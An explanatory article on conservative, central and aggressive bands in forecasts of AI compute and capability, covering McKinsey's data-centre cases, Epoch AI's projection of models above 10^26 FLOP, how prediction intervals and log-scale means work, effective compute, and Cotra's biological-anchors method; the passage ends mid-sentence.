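# Conservative, central and aggressive bands in forecasts of AI compute and capability

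## What are conservative, central and aggressive bands?

A three-band forecast projects one quantity as three curves, called bands. The middle curve, or central case, usually extends a recent trend unchanged. The lower curve shows slower growth and has a label such as "conservative", "low" or "constrained", while the upper curve shows faster growth and is labelled "aggressive", "high" or "accelerated". Demographers and energy agencies have used this format for decades, and AI forecasters now use it for company spending on data centres, the electricity those centres consume, and the computation needed to train AI models. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications on a chip.

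*The cost of compute*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, gives three cases for how much AI data centre capacity the world will add between 2025 and 2030, measured in gigawatts (GW) of power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Case | New AI data-centre capacity, 2025–2030 | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion |
| Middle | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion |
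| Accelerated | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion |

In the constrained case, supply-chain problems, technological disruption and geopolitical uncertainty hold building back. In the accelerated case these barriers ease. McKinsey gives no probability for any of the three cases, and writes of "critical uncertainties that cannot yet be quantified". It uses the middle case through the rest of the article, adds $1.5 trillion for data centres that do ordinary computing, and rounds the total of $6.7 trillion up to the "$7 trillion race" of the title. Other firms then repeat the middle number. *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies* (July 2025), from the bank MUFG, labels the $5.2 trillion the "baseline scenario", ranks it and the accelerated case alongside the ten largest national economies, and leaves the constrained case to a second chart.

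*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, projects how many notable models will have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train by 2030. The projection is 61 on the "conservative" curve, 235 on the median curve and 528 on the "aggressive" curve.

The curves in such a chart may also stay close together for years before they diverge. McKinsey's *Powering AI*, a 2026 forecast of electricity demand from data centres in the United States, has three scenarios. It treats demand up to 2030, at about 121 GW, as relatively certain in all three, because companies have already announced projects, secured places in the queue for grid connections and published their spending plans. The scenarios diverge between 2030 and 2035.

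### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, with or without a probability. A projection extends a trend or runs a model forward on stated assumptions, and a scenario is the calculation for one set of assumptions. One projection may include several scenarios.

It is easy to confuse a projection with a prediction. The World Bank notes in its climate knowledge portal that a projection becomes a prediction once someone brands it "most likely". McKinsey's article introduces $5.2 trillion as the result of one of three scenarios, but a section heading omits that condition and reads "AI demand alone will require $5.2 trillion in investment".

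Some forecasts depend on their assumptions much more than others. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), the report of a workshop on forecasting methods, contrasts two questions about American students. The number of people aged 18 to 21 six years from now is almost certain, because they are already 12 to 15 years old and death rates at that age hardly change. The number who will enrol in college depends on school completion, job prospects and financial aid, so a forecast of enrolment is conditional on assumptions about all three. Training compute in 2030 resembles enrolment because it depends on investments not yet decided and chips not yet made.

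### What a band can mean

Some forecasters place their bands at percentiles. The outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below the median (50th percentile), and a 90% chance of falling below the 90th percentile. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles is an 80% prediction interval. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) defines such an interval as an upper and a lower limit between which the future value should lie with a prescribed probability.

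Forecast dates can have percentiles too, and a chart could show either the median or the most likely year (the mode) as the "central" estimate. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord on when AI will transform the world, reproduces the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, and his median is 2030. His mode is 2028, though he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then.

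An advantage of percentile bands is that they can be tested against outcomes. Coverage is the share of cases in which the outcome fell inside the published range, and sound 80% intervals should have coverage of about 80%. A single miss is weak evidence against them, since even perfect 80% intervals miss one time in five. Over many forecasts, the intervals usually prove too narrow. Chatfield reports that more than 5% of outcomes typically fall outside 95% intervals. Among the reasons he gives are that the forecaster may have picked the wrong model and that the process itself may change. He describes a test by the statistician David Draper of ten econometric models proposed for predicting the price of oil from data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price.

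Chatfield also cautions against reading a band from left to right as if it were a path. A 95% interval for each month of the coming year implies a 5% chance of a miss in any one month. The chance of at least one miss during the year is much larger, and would be 46% if the twelve errors were independent. The effect is weaker for a compute curve because errors in a growth trend carry over from one year to the next, but the whole path is still less likely to stay between the outer bands than the value for any single year.

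Other forecasters present the outer bands as plausible extremes and give no probability, as Epoch AI does with its conservative and aggressive curves. Readers cannot tell whether the chance of landing beyond an extreme is one in five or one in a hundred, so nobody can later judge whether the curves were well placed. The National Research Council warns about a similar problem with high and low scenarios, which forecasters sometimes build from the statistical confidence limits on one input, such as the rate of economic growth. Those limits may be sound, but the forecast also depends on other inputs and on the model that combines them, so the outcome need not fall between the two scenarios "with any degree of confidence".

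A band can also be a what-if calculation, which does not imply that the outer curves are extreme or that the middle one is likely. The US Energy Information Administration's Annual Energy Outlook for 2026 contains 11 cases for American energy up to 2050, and EIA (2026) describes their outcomes as "not predictions of what will happen". The agency's head, Tristan Abbey, called the outlook a tool for "alternative futures analysis" when EIA released it in April. The economic-growth cases in EIA's *AEO2026 Release Presentation* (2026) look like a three-band forecast, with growth of 1.2%, 1.7% and 2.2% a year, but the agency has renamed the middle case from "Reference" to "Counterfactual Baseline". If energy use in 2035 falls outside all the cases, the assumptions may have failed even though the calculation was right. The calculation can be tested by putting the economic growth and fuel prices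 that actually occurred into the model and checking whether it reproduces actual energy use.

Readers can't tell from the labels which of these meanings applies. The online text *Choice under uncertainty* explains a prediction interval as a "best case" and a "worst case", with a very small chance of an outcome beyond them. In *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of a standard forecasting textbook from OTexts, "best", "middle" and "worst" are scenarios, each of which may have a low probability. One chart can also combine several meanings. Epoch AI shades an 80% interval around each of its three curves, but the shading reflects uncertainty only in the inputs that stay the same in all three scenarios, so its outer edges are not the 10th and 90th percentiles of the whole forecast.

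A reader can work out an average or the chance of passing some limit from percentiles, but not from McKinsey's three cases. The simple average of those cases is $5.6 trillion, but using that figure assumes that the cases are equally likely and that no other outcome is possible, and McKinsey claims neither.

### Logarithmic scales and the middle line

In Epoch AI's median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold every year, or about 2,000-fold in five years. On an ordinary chart 20 centimetres high, the starting value would be a tenth of a millimetre above the axis, so forecasters prefer a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same height. Growth at a constant rate then appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate, and a slowdown appears as a bend.

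A logarithmic scale also suits growth forecasts because their errors tend to be similar in size as ratios but very different as amounts. McKinsey's accelerated case is 1.64 times its middle case, which is 1.60 times its constrained case, so the three are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, even though the gaps between them are 80 GW and 47 GW. Chatfield notes more generally that when a quantity grows steadily and cannot fall below zero, forecast errors skew towards the high side, and taking logarithms usually makes them more symmetric.

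For this reason forecasters often fit the trend to the logarithms and convert the result back at the end. The conversion preserves percentiles but not the mean. If 10% of outcomes lie below 28 on the logarithmic scale, then 10% lie below 10²⁸ FLOP, and Chatfield confirms that a 95% interval is still a 95% interval. The converted middle line is the median of the possible outcomes, as both Hyndsight's *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) and SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* explain, and the mean is higher.

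Suppose that 10²⁸, 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ FLOP are equally likely outcomes. The median is 10²⁹, but the mean is 3.7 × 10²⁹ because the largest outcome adds ten times as much to the sum as the middle one.

We can also treat the same three numbers as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution of outcomes, meaning that the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve.

1. In powers of ten the percentiles are 28, 29 and 30. On a bell curve the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, so one standard deviation is 1/1.28, or 0.78 powers of ten.
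2. The formula for the mean needs natural logarithms. One power of ten is 2.30 in natural logarithms, so the standard deviation σ is 0.78 × 2.30, or about 1.80.
3. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). Here that factor is e^1.61, or about 5.

The expected amount of compute is therefore about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, five times the central line. This ratio depends heavily on the width of the bands. If the outer bands were a factor of 3 from the median, the mean would be 1.44 times the median, and if they were a factor of 30 away, it would be 34 times the median.

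The median suits judgments about whether compute is more likely than not to pass some level. The mean would be too high for that purpose, since in this example the actual outcome would fall below it about four times in five. But the mean is better for estimating costs, such as the average electricity bill over many possible futures, if the bill rises in proportion to compute. A planner who mistakes the central line, here the median, for the mean will budget too little.

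The factor of five depends on extreme outcomes. About 70% of the mean comes from the top tenth of the distribution, above 10³⁰ FLOP, and limited supplies of power and chips may well rule out most of those outcomes. If every outcome above 10³⁰ were lowered to 10³⁰, the mean would be about 2.5 times the median. Statistical corrections for the bias also exist, but Demetrescu, Golosnoy and Titova (2020), in *Bias corrections for exponentially transformed forecasts*, compared several on simulated and real data and found that none was best in every case.

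### The word "conservative"

To a forecaster, a conservative estimate stays close to what is familiar, which in AI means slower progress. A safety planner may use the same word for the assumption that leaves the most room for trouble, which can mean faster progress. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on attitudes to risk among machine-learning researchers, quotes a 2001 illustration by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety. The owners of a planned toll bridge would lose money if traffic were light, so their conservative estimate of revenue assumes half the expected traffic. The engineers need the bridge to hold if traffic is heavy, so their conservative estimate of the load assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks.

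Readers of AI forecasts also differ over which curve is cautious, depending on which error they fear. McKinsey's *Powering AI* addresses an industry that fears building too many power plants, but concludes that building too few is the greater near-term risk. An investor who fears stranded plants would treat the constrained curve as the cautious one, while a grid operator who fears shortages would choose the accelerated curve. Epoch AI's counts matter to regulators because laws such as the EU AI Act single out models above a compute threshold. An agency that hired only enough staff for the 61 models on the "conservative" curve would run a greater risk of being understaffed than if it had planned for any other curve on the chart.

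The essay argues that the label "conservative" confuses "sounds normal" with "robust to uncertainty", and that experts who see themselves only as careful predictors end up steering the debate towards greater risks. One commenter suggests that in both uses the word means taking due account of the worst case. For a public forecaster the worst case is a prediction that looks ridiculous afterwards, and for a policymaker it is a disaster. Another commenter objects that the bridge comparison has limits, because no engineer designs for traffic a million times faster than expected. The essay's author replies that the argument concerns dangers to which researchers themselves give roughly a one-in-ten chance, not one in a thousand.

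Planners need a probability to know how much risk lies beyond the aggressive curve. If the curve is at the 90th percentile, a planner who builds for it knows there is a one-in-ten chance of something worse. If it is only a plausible extreme or a what-if case, the planner has a larger number to build for but doesn't know how likely a worse outcome is.

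## How is a three-band projection of AI compute built?

Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. For each year, it estimates the compute of the world's largest training run, assigns smaller amounts of compute to that year's other models, and counts all the models above the threshold.

### The compute of the largest run

The size of the largest run comes from an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

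compute of the largest run = hardware spending × performance per dollar × duration

Hardware spending is the purchase price of the whole cluster, including chips, servers, switches and cables. It is not the cost of the run, because the owner can use the cluster again. Performance per dollar is the number of FLOP per second that one dollar of this hardware delivers in practice, and duration is the length of the run. The starting values for early 2025 give a plausible result:

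1. The researchers start from Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. A training run may get half of that out of it. With its share of servers and networking the chip costs $24,000 to $48,000, so at $34,000 a dollar buys about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second.
2. They date this value to July 2023 and let it grow 1.3-fold a year. By the start of 2025 a dollar buys about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second.
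3. The largest cluster at that time cost about $3 billion, which makes 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
4. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the total is about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI's list of large models.

The growth rates multiply in the same way. Spending grows about 3-fold a year, performance per dollar 1.3-fold and duration 1.13-fold, and 3 × 1.3 × 1.13 is 4.4, close to the reported 4.6. The researchers calculated spending growth from compute growth and the other two factors (4.6 / (1.3 × 1.13) is 3.1, which they round to 3), so this agreement is not independent evidence for the trend.

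The median band's 2030 value is lower than a plain extension of the trend, although Epoch AI describes the band as one. The band has a $200 billion cluster in 2030, but $3 billion that tripled every year would pass $200 billion in late 2028 and reach about $730 billion at the start of 2030. Growing from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years takes only a 2.3-fold increase each year. With the other two factors unchanged, compute then grows about 3.4-fold a year, and the largest run of 2030 takes about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would give 1.2 × 10³⁰, more than four times as much.

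### From one run to a count of models

The largest run sets the upper limit on compute. To place the other models, the researchers take the notable models from 2010 to 2024 and express each model's compute as a fraction of the largest run's. In the resulting distribution, a few models are near the top and many are far below it. The researchers adjust the upper end so that it contains the number of "near-frontier" models they expect, meaning models with more than 10% of the largest run's compute. Then they draw as many models from the distribution as they expect developers to release that year and count those above 10²⁶ FLOP.

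The calculation has six inputs. Performance per dollar, duration and the distribution of compute are the same in all three bands, apart from the adjustment at the upper end. The other three differ between bands, and their 2030 values are below, with the resulting counts.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
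| Notable models released per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Near-frontier models | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| **Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030** | **61** | **235** | **528** |

On the conservative path, developers finish the clusters already under construction, which cost around $10 billion each, but disappointing progress deters them from larger runs, and spending levels off. On the aggressive path, investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue from automation within a decade, and power and capital become the limits only at about $1 trillion. The report's text puts the uncertainty in spending at about 300-fold, but $30 billion and $1 trillion are 33-fold apart.

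The median band assumes that the number of models released each year keeps growing by 18% a year, the average since 2010. In the conservative band, the annual number rises by three or four each year, and this straight line fits the data from 2010 to 2024 better. It scored 59 on the Bayesian information criterion, against 71 for the exponential. This criterion rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, and lower scores are better. With data from 2000 onward, the exponential fits better, scoring 112 against 124 for the line. The researchers chose the exponential for the median partly for this reason and partly because AI publications have grown exponentially. The gap between 68 models a year in the conservative band and 162 in the median therefore comes largely from the choice of starting date and curve.

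The aggressive band uses growth of 25% a year in the number of notable models with known compute, the rate from 2010 to 2021. That number has fallen slightly since 2021, but this band treats the whole fall as a reporting lag, because a paper may need years to collect enough citations for its model to qualify as notable.

The count also treats a model and the versions its developer makes by further training as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, are a single entry. Models far below the frontier often don't qualify as notable. When the report came out, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. By 2030 the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold will be far below the frontier, so the full count of models above it could be several times higher than any of the three bands.

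### Where judgement comes in

The researchers used opinion as well as historical trends to set the outer bands, because the trends alone do not determine them. On 24 March 2025 they asked 13 members of Epoch AI's staff for a median, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile for spending on the largest run in 2028 and for the number of near-frontier models in 2027. The paths the researchers chose for those inputs pass close to the average answers. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the bands match researchers' judgement, but the 13 people work for the institute that assembled the trend data, so their agreement adds little outside evidence.

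An older staff forecast influenced the aggressive band more directly. In July 2024, staff members' 90th-percentile forecasts averaged 25 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. To match that average, the researchers set the share of each year's models near the frontier at 18% in the aggressive band, which gives the 56 in the table.

The researchers then lowered two of the three spending paths after checking how much electricity training would require. In the median band, all models together use about five times the compute of the largest run, and the check covered the power needed by the chips for all of this training. In an early version, the power needed in 2030 was unreasonably high in both the median and aggressive bands, so they cut the median cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion and the aggressive one from $2 trillion to $1 trillion.

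After the cuts, training in the median band needs about 50 GW in 2030, compared with a forecast of around 100 GW for all AI worldwide. The aggressive band needs about 700 GW, roughly the highest forecast in a report by the research organisation RAND, so almost all of the forecast power would have to go to training. It would also need up to $13 trillion of hardware, almost half of American GDP. Epoch AI calls such an outcome "plausible but unlikely". The top of the aggressive band is therefore the largest cluster that RAND's highest power forecast allows, and an error in that forecast would move the band too.

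The researchers could also draw on an earlier study in which Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of several constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
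| Delays in passing data through the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with power as the first limiting factor. The estimate of the run's power use starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. The run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but chips would be four times as efficient, lower numerical precision would double the efficiency again, and the run could last three times as long. Together these factors reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise about 200-fold instead of 5,000-fold, to 6 GW.

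A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is close to the 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP implied by the median band's $200 billion cluster. The same arithmetic gives about 4 × 10²⁸ for the conservative band and 1.3 × 10³⁰ for the aggressive one. The aggressive figure is possible only near the upper end of the estimates for power across several sites. The feasibility study covers only what suppliers could physically provide, so the spending input has to account for whether anyone would pay for a run of that size.

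### What the shaded intervals cover

The researchers make the shaded 80% interval around each band by repeating the calculation many times with different values for performance per dollar, duration and the distribution of compute. For example, the 10th percentile for duration keeps the longest run at 100 days, while the 90th percentile lets it grow by 31% a year and level off at about nine months. Spending, the number of models and the number near the frontier follow the same paths in every repetition, because those paths define the band. The interval therefore gives the range of counts to expect if these three inputs follow their paths exactly.

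A range for the forecast as a whole would also need a probability for each path. If the paths have probabilities *w*, and *F*(*x*) is the chance within a band that the count is at most *x*, then

P(count ≤ *x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*x*) + *w*₃*F*₃(*x*)

The simulations provide the three *F* values, but Epoch AI assigns no probabilities to the paths. Even with probabilities, the formula would leave out all the paths in between and combinations such as high spending with few models. The conservative band combines low spending with a high concentration of compute in one or two companies, a combination the researchers say "isn't necessarily likely".

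To test the count's sensitivity, the researchers moved one input at a time from its low to its high value and recorded the change. The distribution of compute and the total number of models had the most consistent effect, so the three inputs that define the bands are not the ones that matter most. Spending had a smaller effect, but the researchers varied it between bands because a single dollar figure is easier to interpret than the shape of a distribution. The number of near-frontier models matters a great deal at first and very little by 2030, when 10²⁶ FLOP is far below the frontier in every band.

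A 33-fold range in spending produces less than a 9-fold range in the number of models above the threshold, even with two other inputs moving in the same direction, because a bigger cluster adds few models once the largest run is hundreds of times above the threshold. The bands differ more at higher thresholds. The first model above 10²⁸ FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive band, 2028 in the median band and 2029 in the conservative band.

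### Testing the projection

In an appendix, the researchers back-tested their method by leaving out recent data. They fitted the trend to models released up to 2022 and predicted how many new models in 2024 would exceed each of four compute thresholds. The predictions were off by 5 models on average. When they used only data up to 2019, before GPT-3 and the language models that followed it, the average error was 8.5 models.

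Epoch AI concludes that the projections to 2030 are "in the right ballpark", but the back-test only partly supports the method. The back-test extended the average trend in training compute directly, without the identity or any forecast of spending, so it did not test the inputs that separate the bands. Both versions predicted 2024, for which the data were probably still incomplete. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, left 2024 out of their own fit for that reason. The back-test also did not measure how often the real count falls between the conservative and aggressive bands.

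Kumar and Manning's forecast, published a month before Epoch AI's, shows how much the result depends on the method. It uses the same database but starts from total AI compute instead of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning had two estimates of the total's annual growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold. They gave the lower one three times the weight, a choice they call subjective, and got 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

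The simulation's median is 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's median band reaches 80 models about a year earlier. Unlike the three bands, the simulation's interval has a stated probability, because the simulation varies compute growth, the largest run's share and the division among sizes together. That probability still depends on assumptions the simulation holds fixed, such as the 40% and 30% shares.

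### The count so far

Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 in the conservative band, 30 in the median band and 80 in the aggressive band. With a few weeks left, published estimates have put only about three models above that threshold.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only two estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The researchers label the Claude Opus 4 figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ speculative. Epoch AI's August 2026 table of model data adds xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ but no longer has an estimate for Claude Opus 4. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵, below 10²⁶. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is still the largest known training run on Epoch AI's summary page.

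The August table doesn't show that even the conservative band was too high, because it has no compute figure for nearly all the leading models of 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as dataset size and training duration for several of their most demanding systems. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI can sometimes infer compute from benchmark scores, but in tests on models with known compute these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move GPT-5 above the threshold or Claude Opus 4 below it. Of the three models above the threshold, only Grok-3 and Grok 4 would stay there after such an error, but the many models without an estimate could bring the true count to 10 or more.

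Other evidence on the inputs is mixed. Spending has matched or exceeded the median band. The Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle had a capital cost of about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI, which is more than the conservative band allows for the largest cluster in 2030. The comparison is rough because that figure covers the whole site, not only the hardware for one training run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold.

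Hardware has also improved faster than assumed in the median band. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026), compared with 1.3-fold in the projection. Training runs have also lengthened faster than projected, by 1.4-fold a year since 2020 according to another Epoch AI analysis, compared with 1.13-fold. They cannot keep lengthening at this rate, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and the trend reaches that limit around 2027. After that, developers would need more chips to keep compute growing at the same rate.

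The number of models is running below the median path, which grows 18% a year. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's database, counts 119 notable models in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Later additions to the database may raise the recent figures, and the series includes models without a compute estimate, which the projection leaves out. Still, two years of decline fit the conservative path better than the other two.

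Developers may also have spent their money on experiments rather than very large runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put much of their compute into finding the best training recipe before committing to a long and costly run. Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, which gave competitors little reason to hurry. The identity leaves out this choice because it assumes that whoever buys the largest cluster will use it for one very large run.

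### A 2026 forecast with one line

Some newer forecasts have no bands. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects the world's AI computing capacity as a single line, rising from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. Growth slows from around 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold in 2031 because chip factories cannot expand fast enough. In Epoch AI's median band, by contrast, spending growth stays high until 2030 and then slows to 20% a year.

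The authors check the forecast against the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. They expect about 700 machines by 2031, enough in theory for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI chips, the total would be 390 to 430 GW, just above the forecast. Since about 30 GW already existed, the forecast needs roughly 40% to 44% of the machines' output. The authors draw no low or high line for a smaller or larger share going to AI chips. The scenario's alternative ending changes only Europe's share of the total, from about 5% to 15%.

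The forecast builds on Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. Dean multiplied growth in chip efficiency (1.35-fold a year) by growth in chip production (1.65-fold) to get 2.25-fold growth in the world's AI compute. He expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold because its share of the total would rise by half each year. Kumar and Manning took their 3.4-fold estimate from the same work, so their forecast and Europe 2031 are not independent.

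A company's share of compute cannot keep rising indefinitely. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that the top laboratories may hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, and that their compute would then grow only as fast as chip production. This slowdown would pull the largest run below the median band even if total spending stayed high.

In 2025 Epoch AI lowered its median and aggressive projections of cluster size, partly because it expected all AI to have about 100 GW in 2030. According to Stanford HAI, AI data centres already had 29.6 GW by the end of 2025, so reaching 100 GW by the end of 2029 would require growth of only 35% a year. The projection in Europe 2031 implies roughly 300 GW in 2030. If that is right, Epoch AI's 100 GW limit was about a third of what it should have been.

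## How does a compute projection become a capability forecast?

Epoch AI's median band implies a largest training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. To predict what the resulting model could do, a forecaster has to estimate how much more efficiently future algorithms will use each FLOP, then choose a rule that links the combined total to performance. Both steps add uncertainty. Over five years, uncertainty about algorithms can widen a band more than uncertainty about spending does.

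### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers can measure it by comparing how much compute successive models needed to reach the same score. If a new training method needs 10²⁶ FLOP to match a result that used to take 3 × 10²⁶, it is three times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, and forecasters express it in FLOP at the efficiency of some starting year.

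Published estimates of algorithmic progress run from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At the lower rate, the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 14 months, and at the higher rate every 5 months. Applied to the median band's 2030 run, the two rates give very different totals:

1. At 1.8-fold a year, algorithms become 1.8⁵, or about 19, times as efficient in five years. The run of 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP is then worth 4.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of early 2025.
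2. At 5.3-fold a year, the gain is 5.3⁵, or about 4,200, and the same run is worth 1.1 × 10³³ FLOP.
3. The higher total is about 220 times the lower one.

Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive bands differ 33-fold in spending on the largest cluster. A forecaster who knew the 2030 cluster's exact price, speed and running time would still face a range wider than 33-fold.

The factor of 220 assumes that one rate holds for all five years and that we don't know which. If the rate instead varied at random within the same limits from year to year, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the five-year range would shrink to about 11-fold. But the estimates differ on the average rate, and an error in the average would recur every year instead of cancelling.

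### Linking compute to performance

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives a simple rule for converting training compute into benchmark scores. Scores on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, had recently risen by about 14 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The gain was 19 points on a set of hard competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored about 20 points higher on GPQA than its predecessor GPT-4o, which Epoch AI considers roughly in line with the rule.

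Training compute explains only about 45% of the variation in GPQA scores. At 14 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 220-fold range corresponds to about 33 points on a 100-point scale. The real effect of compute is probably smaller, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and to have better algorithms. The 14 points therefore already include some algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who applies that slope to effective compute counts the progress twice.

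The rule fails at both ends of the scale. A score can't rise above 100%, and if models still perform at chance, nobody can say how much more compute they need before they start to improve. Training compute also leaves out the compute used to answer questions. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and Epoch AI notes that a new kind of training made this much more effective and led to breakthroughs on several benchmarks.

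### Biological anchors

Another approach sets a threshold and asks when developers will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used it in a 2020 report on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky summarised the method for lay readers (Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls it the best available guess despite its many uncertain inputs). It has four main steps:

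1. Estimate the size of the model. The report puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumes that a transformative model would need to be ten times as large, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains.
2. Estimate the cost of practice. A model learns by trial and error, so a task that takes hours of thought per attempt costs far more to learn than one that takes a second.
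3. Project how much compute developers can afford, as hardware gets cheaper, algorithms improve and the largest budgets grow to $1 trillion or more.
4. Find the year in which the affordable compute reaches the required amount.

The reviewers disagreed most about how much it would cost to train a model through practice. An essay may take hours to write, but a model can learn to write a good next sentence and then repeat that step, so the length of the whole task may not affect the cost. If each attempt instead took days or months of thought, training a model ten times the size of a human brain would have cost around a million trillion dollars when Karnofsky wrote, far more than all the wealth in the world.

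Cotra used several possible compute requirements, called anchors. Three assume short, medium or long tasks. Others start from the computation a brain performs during a person's upbringing, from the human genome, or from the computation of all animals in evolutionary history. Settings that need little compute are called "aggressive" because they give early dates, and settings that need a lot are called "conservative". Karnofsky considers the evolution anchor very conservative, since machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection.

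Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a single distribution, so her forecast has probabilities, unlike Epoch AI's three spending paths. She estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, later kept the model but changed its inputs. The dates moved a great deal:

| | Cotra's best guess (2020) | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive setting |
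|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms double in efficiency every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Hardware doubles in efficiency every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model size compared with the brain | 10 times | about a third | a tenth |
| Weight on upbringing and short-task anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% |
| Weight on evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 10th percentile | about 2032 | about 2025 | before 2025 |
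| **Median** | **about 2052** | **about 2036** | **about 2032** |
| 75th percentile | about 2085 | about 2052 | about 2038 |

Using the middle of Cotra's range for algorithmic progress and her figure for hardware progress, a dollar buys roughly ten times as much effective compute every 4.3 years. If the compute requirement is proportional to model size, assuming a model a third of the brain's size instead of ten times its size cuts the requirement about 30-fold. That change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six and a half years at constant spending, and by less if budgets grow.

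Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year, and Hobbhahn's best guess, about 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold, are both below the slow end of the 1.8 to 5.3 range. Hobbhahn says that he listed his disagreements with Cotra first and didn't select those that would shorten the timeline, and his assumption of slower hardware growth lengthens it. In December 2023 he added that even his aggressive setting now looked too slow, and moved his median to 2030 or earlier. Cotra had brought hers forward to about 2040 in August 2022.

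### Bounds instead of dates

Karnofsky accepts most of the criticism of the method. In Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says it is unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI in one giant run of blind trial and error, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle. Climate models try to include every major factor that affects temperature, while this method leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, such as training data and new ideas. He therefore uses it to judge which probabilities are defensible:

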